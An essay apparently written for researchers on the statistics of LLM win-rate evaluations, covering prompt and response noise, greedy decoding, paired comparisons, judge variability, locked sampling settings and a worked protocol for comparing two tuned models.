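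With one response per prompt, the two parts of the variance add up to μ(1 − μ)/N, where μ is the average of p. The total error then depends only on the win rate and the number of prompts, not on how the noise is split between the two parts. Published figures fit this well. For example, *ConfPO* lists a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a DPO model that won 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and the formula also gives √(0.16 × 0.84 / 805), or 1.3 points.

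Miller works through a case in which p is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of p² is then 1/3, so Var(p) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, that gives:

| Responses per prompt | Judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 1.76 points |
| 2 | 1,610 | 1.44 points |
| 4 | 3,220 | 1.25 points |
| 10 | 8,050 | 1.11 points |
| Unlimited | – | 1.02 points |

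If more prompts are available, adding them lowers the standard error more than sampling extra responses to the same prompts. Four responses to each of 805 prompts require 3,220 judgments, and the same number of judgments on 3,220 different prompts would give a standard error of 0.88 points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget first on new questions and then on new wordings.

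Whether prompt noise matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about these 805 prompts can ignore prompt noise and bring the remaining error close to zero by sampling enough responses. Researchers who claim that one training method beats another usually mean on prompts in general, so they need to account for both prompt noise and the noise from sampling responses.

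Treating repeated responses to the same prompt as independent makes the standard error too small. Sixteen responses to each of 805 prompts make 12,880 verdicts, which would give a standard error of 0.44 points if they were all independent, but the true figure in Miller's case is 1.08. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) averages each model's eight responses to each of 200 prompts before comparing models. The spread between complete runs also understates the error, because every run uses the same prompts and so the spread doesn't include prompt noise.

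### Greedy decoding as a way to cut noise

Greedy decoding removes response noise, but Miller advises against using it to make a win rate more precise, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" Suppose, in the same case, that a single token decides each verdict. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so p becomes 1 on the half of the prompts where it was above 0.5, and 0 on the rest. Var(p) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which triples the minimum variance, and drawing more responses can't reduce it.

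Lowering the temperature can also change the average win rate. If p is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 at temperature 1, the win rate is 67%. Greedy decoding wins wherever p was above 1/2, which is three-quarters of the prompts, so its win rate is 75%. Var(p) rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Miller calls the shift in the average a bias, and it is one for someone who wants the win rate at temperature 1. Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at the new temperature. If users will decode greedily, the correct win rate is 75%.

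Greedy decoding triples the prompt variance from 1/12 to 1/4, but this is no more than the total variance with one sampled response per prompt, which is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. However, the evaluator can no longer reduce the noise by averaging several responses to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Response noise was the larger part at temperature 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

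The bias is sometimes tiny. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tests whether models keep to limits on disclosing private details. On 1,000 inputs, Llama-3.1-8B broke the limits 12.3% of the time under greedy decoding and 11.7% on average over five runs at temperature 1. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9.7% and 9.6%. But on Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B scored about five points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, so an evaluator can't assume the two settings give similar results.

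Greedy runs are easier to repeat, at least if the server returns the same output for the same input, but repeating a run on the same prompts does not reduce the noise from the choice of prompts. An evaluator who wants both repeatability and averaging can sample several responses per prompt and publish them so that others can judge the same text.

### Two tuned models on the same prompts

Most readers want to know the gap between two models, and both models normally answer the same prompts. Suppose models A and B each give one response to 800 prompts, and a judge compares every response with the same reference:

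| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 300 | 70 |
| A loses | 50 | 380 |

A wins 46.25% of prompts and B wins 43.75%, a gap of 2.5 points. Both models got the same verdict on 680 of the 800 prompts, and those prompts add nothing to the gap. If each prompt scores +1 when only A wins, −1 when only B wins and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores is 120/800 − 0.025² = 0.149. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(0.149/800), or 1.4 points. This makes the gap 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the models had answered different prompts, the standard error would have been 2.5 points.

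This is called a paired comparison. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test for win-or-loss verdicts and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded scores. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where the verdicts differ. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard of tests with right answers. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

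Pairing removes only the prompt noise that the two models share. In Miller's case, even two copies of one model, sampled once each, would get different verdicts on a third of the prompts. The variance of the gap is

[ Var(p_A − p_B) + E[p_A(1 − p_A)]/K + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]/K ] / N

where p_A and p_B are the two models' win probabilities on a prompt. Let both be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Var(p_A − p_B) is then 1/12. On 805 prompts, the gap has a standard error of 2.3 points with one response from each model, 1.8 with two, and about 1.0 with very many. Greedy decoding would give about 2.0 if one token decides each verdict and the two sets of probabilities are related in a standard way (a normal copula). It does slightly better than one sampled response here, because similar models often share the same most likely answer, but two sampled responses beat it.

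Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Their scores on 500 software problems differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Using the same random numbers for both models can reduce the noise further. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran models with the same random seed at every step, so that two models with the same token probabilities would pick the same token. On tests with right answers, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% when the models were very similar, such as compressed versions of one model. Two models tuned from the same SFT model may be similar enough to benefit.

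Using the same seeds for both models is safe when each is compared against a stored reference, because each win rate depends on only one model's responses and its average doesn't change. In a head-to-head comparison, sharing seeds changes the quantity being measured. Two identical models with the same seed write the same response and always tie, while with separate seeds each wins some of the time. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama with its 8-bit version on 500 chat questions, using ten seeds for each. They found no statistically significant difference with separate seeds, but the original came out ahead with shared seeds.

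### A stored response from a sampled opponent

AlpacaEval 2 uses a single response sampled from GPT-4 Turbo as the reference for each prompt. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses a win rate that averages over both models' responses. Estimating that win rate with one stored reference response adds a separate error, because the response may be better or worse than GPT-4 Turbo's average response to that prompt.

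Suppose the opponent writes a strong response half the time and a weak one otherwise, and the tested model beats the strong ones with probability 0.3 and the weak ones with probability 0.7. The true win rate is then 50% on every prompt. With one stored opponent response per prompt, the tested model's win probability p is 0.3 on some prompts and 0.7 on others, so Var(p) is 0.04. On 805 prompts, this variance alone gives a standard error of 0.7 points, and sampling more responses from the tested model will not reduce it.

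Every model tested against the same file is compared with the same unusually strong and weak reference responses, so much of this error cancels when an evaluator compares two tuned models. The error matters more for a claim that a model beats GPT-4 Turbo itself. An evaluator who draws K responses per prompt from the tested model can also store K reference responses and pair them one to one. This reduces the sampling noise from both models without requiring extra judgments.

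### Averaging and keeping the best

An evaluator who samples K responses per prompt can average the verdicts on them or keep only the best response. Averaging estimates the same win rate as sampling one response, but more precisely. Keeping the best raises the chance of a win on a prompt from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K, if whoever picks the response always recognises a winner. In Miller's case, the win rate is 50% with one response or an average of four, 80% with the best of four, and 94% with the best of 16.

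Best-of-K can also change the ranking, because it favors models whose responses to the same prompt vary more. Suppose model A wins half the time on every prompt, while model B always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the rest. Both have a win rate of 50%. With the best of four responses per prompt, A's win rate rises to 94% and B's stays at 50%.

The number of responses sampled per prompt can change how models rank. *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos of laboratory procedures, found that MiniMax H3 led on single samples but fell behind Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0 when the best of three videos was kept. On 40 tasks, this raised MiniMax H3's score by only 2.5 points, from 55.3 to 57.8, while Seedance 2.0 gained 14.0 points and Wan 3.0 gained 11.1.

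Best-of-K fairly measures a product that draws K responses and uses a reward model to choose one, as in Rafailov and colleagues' best-of-N baseline. If the benchmark's own judge chooses the response, the result describes a system that no user has. Picking the best temperature after seeing the scores is a separate problem, which inflates a win rate through luck across the whole benchmark.

### Measured noise in judged comparisons

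Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured prompt and response noise separately on MT-Bench. Five models each gave ten responses to all 80 questions, and the same five models judged every response on a scale of 1 to 10. These are the variances of a single score:

| Source | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.53 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
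| Response | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choice of judge | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Residual | 1.49 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Prompt noise was about four to eight times as large as response noise for the first three models, and response noise was too small to measure for the other two. The choice of judge mattered more than random variation in either model's sampled responses. The judges were stricter with some models than with others, which affects the gap between two models in a way that uniform strictness would not. Three different models ranked first depending on the judge, and Qwen tied for first when it was the judge, although it ranked last by consensus.

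Wang reports nearly the opposite for tests with right answers, where response noise was usually larger than prompt noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. The two findings may be compatible, because Wang measured gaps between models, which exclude the difficulty that both models share, while Zhu and colleagues measured each model's own score. Scores on a 10-point scale also behave differently from wins and losses.

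Neither study used win rates against a reference response, but the 16 sampled runs of Llama-3-8B that Song and colleagues made on AlpacaEval 2 allow a rough estimate. The runs' win rates had a standard deviation of 0.88 points. At a win rate of 29%, one run should have a total standard error of about 1.6 points, so variation from sampling responses would account for about 30% of the variance. Sampling unlimited responses per prompt would then lower the standard error only to about 1.3 points. The estimate is loose because it applies the formula for plain win rates to length-controlled ones.

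The judge's inconsistency seems to matter less. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same responses from ten models ten times at temperature 0. Two runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. Ayyagari then tested whether each model was reliably ahead of the one ranked just below it. Prompt noise alone left six of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2, and adding the judge's noise changed neither count.

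### Detecting a gap of two or three points

To find the number of prompts needed, an evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and how often to detect it. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap, Miller's formula is

N = 7.85 × [ Var(p_A − p_B) + E[p_A(1 − p_A)]/K + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]/K ] / δ²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The table gives the number of prompts when both models' win probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.5 is Miller's assumption, and 0.9 may be closer to the truth for two tunings of one SFT model.

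| Responses per prompt, each model | 3 points, correlation 0.5 | 2 points, correlation 0.5 | 3 points, correlation 0.9 | 2 points, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,630 | 8,180 | 3,050 | 6,870 |
| 2 | 2,180 | 4,910 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 3,270 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 2,290 | 440 | 980 |
| Unlimited | 730 | 1,640 | 150 | 330 |

Miller gives 969 as the number of prompts needed to detect a three-point gap without response noise. That figure uses 1/9 for Var(p_A − p_B), but a correlation of 0.5 between p_A and p_B gives a variance of 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730.

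AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts are too few to detect a gap of two or three points with one response per prompt. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting a three-point gap would take about 37 responses per prompt from each model, or nearly 60,000 judgments, and no number of responses would be enough to detect a two-point gap. At a correlation of 0.9, five responses per prompt are enough for a three-point gap and 14 for a two-point gap. Extra responses are therefore most useful for comparing closely related models, as most papers on DPO variants do. Win rates far from 50% require fewer prompts, about a third fewer at 20%.

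Head-to-head comparisons also require many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives 2.63/δ² as the number of independent judgments needed for a 90% chance of distinguishing a win rate from 50%, where δ is its distance from 50%. A true win rate of 53% takes about 2,900 judgments, and 52% takes about 6,600. These figures don't account for ties, which make the difference harder to detect.

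A badly chosen reference model wastes many prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the reference on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. If one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference. Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative reference and 1,372 with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a reference model from the middle of the ranking.

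## What a protocol should fix and report

To run models at a shared temperature, at their own temperatures or across a range of temperatures, the evaluator must be able to set the temperature, which many commercial models no longer allow. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested how far 205 models could count identical items and requested greedy decoding from all of them. The temperature setting had no effect for 33 models. The 27 models in OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family reject the parameter. Five Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, either reject it or silently ignore it, and one Google model also ignores it. Another 25 models don't accept a random seed.

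The companies' own documentation describes the same restriction, including for newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows temperature and top-p only when the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. According to Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, the same rule has applied since GPT-5.1. Dai and Fan's count is therefore slightly too strict for some GPT-5 models, which accept a temperature when they don't reason.

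Intermediaries can hide a model's restrictions on sampling settings. OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores the sampling parameters Anthropic removed. A researcher could request temperature 0, receive a normal response, and wrongly report that the model used greedy decoding.

### Comparisons with a locked model

When a provider locks a model's temperature, each response is one sample generated with decoding settings that the provider controls. An evaluator can't run the model at the same temperature as the other models or separate the effect of its weights from the effect of its decoding. The evaluator can still find out which service gave better responses on the dates and at the reasoning effort tested.

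That result is not necessarily less repeatable than one at temperature 0. Dai and Fan measured the longest sequence a model could usually count correctly, and repeated the measurement five times on nine locked models. The standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could set to temperature 0, it was 7.2%. The averages were fairly stable even though individual answers changed, but the control group was a single model, and counting is very different from writing a summary.

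Reasoning effort is now the setting that evaluators most need to report for these models. Anthropic sets the default to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so comparing them at default settings runs Fable at higher effort. As with temperature, evaluators can choose the effort level using a separate set of prompts or test several levels.

Most models in papers on DPO variants have open weights, so researchers can still adjust their temperature. Models with locked sampling settings appear in these papers mainly as judges or as sources of reference responses. Publishing the reference responses is enough to keep the opponent the same, although nobody can generate new ones under known settings.

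### Defaults from files, providers and length limits

Evaluators can also use decoding settings that they never chose. According to its documentation, vLLM, a popular program for running open models, applies the settings in a model's generation_config.json file by default if the file exists. An earlier vLLM example, *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, used the file only if the user asked for it. The same script could therefore produce different text after a software update.

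The file can also cancel the effect of a temperature that the evaluator set. In a vLLM (2025) bug discussion, a project member found that the file for Qwen2.5-VL set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. With top-k at 1, only the most likely token remains, so the model decodes greedily at every temperature. A temperature sweep on that server would produce a flat curve, which the evaluator might mistake for strong robustness. A start-up option makes the server ignore the file.

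According to Modular's documentation, its program for running models uses the user's value if there is one, then the value in the model's settings file, and otherwise the program's default. It applies this order to each setting separately, so a user who sets only the temperature may still get the file's top-k, repetition penalty and length limit. If an SFT model's folder contains such a file and a tuned model's folder does not, the two can run with different truncation at the same stated temperature. The safest approach is to send every value explicitly, including those that turn a setting off.

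Commercial providers also have defaults. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default top-p of 0.999 for Claude models that accept the parameter, with top-k off. Even this slight truncation can affect responses, because untruncated sampling would pick from a 0.1% tail at least once in about 18% of 200-token responses.

A model's name doesn't always identify the model that is running. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that advertised many Claude, GPT and Grok models. The eight Claude names they tested gave nearly the same answers, including the same mistakes. The operator later confirmed that it served all eight from a single Opus-class model, and the GPT and Grok names from a small OpenAI model. Evaluators should therefore report the provider as well as the model.

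Length limits can distort a comparison more than a modest change in temperature does. In one test, Dai and Fan limited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 128 tokens, and the limit cut off 400 of 460 replies while the model was still writing out its counting. Its measured counting limit was between 39 and 65 items, but between 320 and 424 when it was allowed 8,192 tokens. In a win-rate comparison, a low limit would hurt whichever model writes longer responses, and preference training often makes responses longer. With reasoning models, a response can end before any visible text appears, because thinking tokens can count towards the limit, as they do on Claude Fable 5.2.

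A protocol should give all models a generous length limit and report how many responses reached it. It should also check empty responses. Dai and Fan found a service that returned errors that looked like successful requests, so a program that didn't check for them would have recorded empty responses, which a judge would count as losses.

### The judge's own decoding

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Verdicts changed less at temperature 0, but those on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the judge could choose only its most likely token. These results can't show how often verdicts on ordinary items change,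 because the sample was only seven borderline items.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. A simple calculation shows what that could do to a win rate. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict with the same probability e on every prompt. Two runs then agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e², and every gap between win rates shrinks by a factor of

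1 − 2e = √(2a − 1)

If a judge gives the same verdict on 70% of repeated pairs, the measured gap is 0.63 times the true gap, so a true gap of 3 points would measure 1.9 on average. Detecting it would take at least 2.5 times as many prompts as with a fully consistent judge. At 95% agreement, the gap would measure 2.8 points. The gap probably shrinks less than this in practice, because verdicts change mostly on close pairs.

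Two other experiments suggest that a higher judge temperature mostly adds noise that averages out. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between average scores and the known order stayed at about 0.88. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran two Qwen3 judges at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that their measured inconsistency barely changed. If a judge's temperature can't be changed, averaging several verdicts is therefore a reasonable substitute for lowering it.

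AlpacaEval 2 uses the judge's token probabilities instead of sampling a verdict. OpenAI no longer returns those probabilities when a model reasons, so this method doesn't work with GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator would have to estimate each probability from repeated verdicts, which costs more.

Averaging one judge's verdicts can't remove the differences between judges that Zhu and colleagues measured. When a single judge scored one response per question, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score.

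An evaluator can rotate the judges by shuffling the prompts and assigning judges in turn, so that each handles an equal share. In simulated evaluations with five judge calls per MT-Bench question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the winner 51% of the time. Having all five judges score one response reduced this to 27%, and rotating them over five responses reduced it to 20%. Rotation cancels the judges' average differences in strictness, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for long responses. To keep comparisons paired, each prompt should have the same judge for every tested model.

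### What official guidance asks for

The most specific official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. The network asks evaluators to document and justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, and to sample several responses per item. It also asks them to keep full logs for both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and all settings.

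For fair decoding, the network calls for the same scoring criteria and judges for every model, but it lets the purpose of the evaluation determine how closely the generation settings must match. This doesn't settle the dispute, and it probably shouldn't, since people compare models for different reasons. Under this approach, "we used temperature 0.7" is an incomplete description unless it comes with a reason.

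The network builds on AI 800-2, a voluntary draft. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments until March 31. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report the results.

The network suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but this split suits win rates poorly. On AlpacaEval 2, it would leave 161 to 242 prompts for the final test, and a 50% win rate would have a standard error of 3.2 to 3.9 points. The network says these shares are only a rule of thumb and the number of items matters more. Choosing among five temperatures requires far fewer prompts than detecting a small gap between two good models, so most of the prompts should go to the final test.

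### Matching the settings to the claim

To claim that one training method is better than another, researchers should start both from the same SFT model and keep the truncation, repetition penalty, length limit, prompt format and judges the same. They should then compare the models at several shared temperatures and at each model's best temperature, found through an equal search on separate prompts. If one method wins every comparison, most objections about decoding don't apply. If the order changes, researchers should report the temperatures at which each method wins. They should also list every setting they tried, including those for the baseline.

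A company choosing a model for its users should fix the system prompt, provider, length limit and reasoning effort it plans to use, and test on prompts from its own users. The temperatures can differ between models, because the company will set them separately. A sweep is useful only for settings the company is willing to change. The report should include the cost and the dates of the test.

An average win rate can also hide variation that users would notice. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. A company that cares about consistency should report how often the verdict changes between responses to the same prompt.

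Researchers need to be able to lower the SFT model's temperature to show that training did more than narrow the distribution. They should include greedy decoding and run the main comparison without truncation, because top-p also narrows the output. The report should give each model's entropy and win rate at every temperature tested. No one can run this test on a model with a locked temperature, so any claim about how training changed its distribution has to come from the company that trained it.

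### A plan for one SFT model and two tuned models

Suppose a research group has an SFT model and two tuned versions, A and B, and wants to test both training claims. It collects 2,005 prompts and uses five to check the software by hand, 500 to choose temperatures and 1,500 for the final test. Every request explicitly specifies top-p 1, no top-k, a repetition penalty of 1.0 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The group also stores four reference responses per prompt, generated by a model of middling strength.

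The group first tests all three models at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the 500 tuning prompts, and picks the best temperature for each. It then runs the final comparisons:

| Stage | Prompts | Responses per prompt, each model | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over five temperatures | 500 | 1 at each temperature | 7,500 |
| Each model at its chosen temperature | 1,500 | 4 | 18,000 |
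| All models at temperature 1 | 1,500 | 2 | 9,000 |
| All models with greedy decoding | 1,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Repeat of 500 earlier verdicts | – | – | 500 |
| Total | | | 39,500 |

The total is lower if a model's chosen temperature is 0 or 1, because some of the runs overlap. Running all five temperatures on the final prompts, with four responses at each temperature above 0, would take 76,500 calls for that stage alone. The tuning prompts already roughly show the middle of the curve.

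Calls rotate among three judges from different companies, and the reference response alternates between first and second place. In the main comparison, each judge receives 2,000 calls per model, with the reference first in exactly half of them. The schedule is the same for all three models. People also label 200 of the pairs, which is enough to reveal a badly biased judge but not to correct a small error. The 500 repeated verdicts measure how consistent the judges are.

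The group names the comparison of A and B at their chosen temperatures as its main result before seeing any final scores. Under the sample-size assumptions for two similar models, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.3 to 3 points, depending on how closely the models' strengths match across prompts. The comparisons at temperature 1 and with greedy decoding can detect gaps of about 4 points.

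Here is an invented set of results:

| Setting | SFT | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 31% | 45% | 44% |
| Chosen temperature | 38% (T = 0.5) | 47% (T = 0.75) | 51% (T = 0.25) |
| Greedy decoding | 36% | 46% | 50% |

B is better than A when each model runs at its chosen temperature and when both use greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the one-point gap is too small to show which model is better. The group can claim that B is better when each model runs at a suitable temperature, but not that it is better at every temperature.

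The SFT column shows how much of the gain required training. At temperature 1, A is 14 points ahead of the SFT model, but lowering the SFT model's temperature to 0.5 closes half of that gap. A is still 9 points ahead when both models use their chosen temperatures, and 10 points ahead with greedy decoding. Training therefore did more than narrow the distribution, although reporting only temperature 1 would have made the gain look larger.

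These results are about two particular models. To make a claim about the training methods, the group could train four copies of A and four of B with different random seeds, and draw one of the four responses per prompt from each copy. The main comparison would need no more judge calls, but training would take four times as much compute. Separate win rates for the copies would show how much the result depends on the training seed.

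The group should publish the prompts, the split between tuning and final prompts, the full request settings, the software versions and the results of the temperature search. It should also publish every response and verdict, and mark the responses that reached the length limit. Other researchers could then evaluate the same responses with new judges, even after a provider has withdrawn the original judges.
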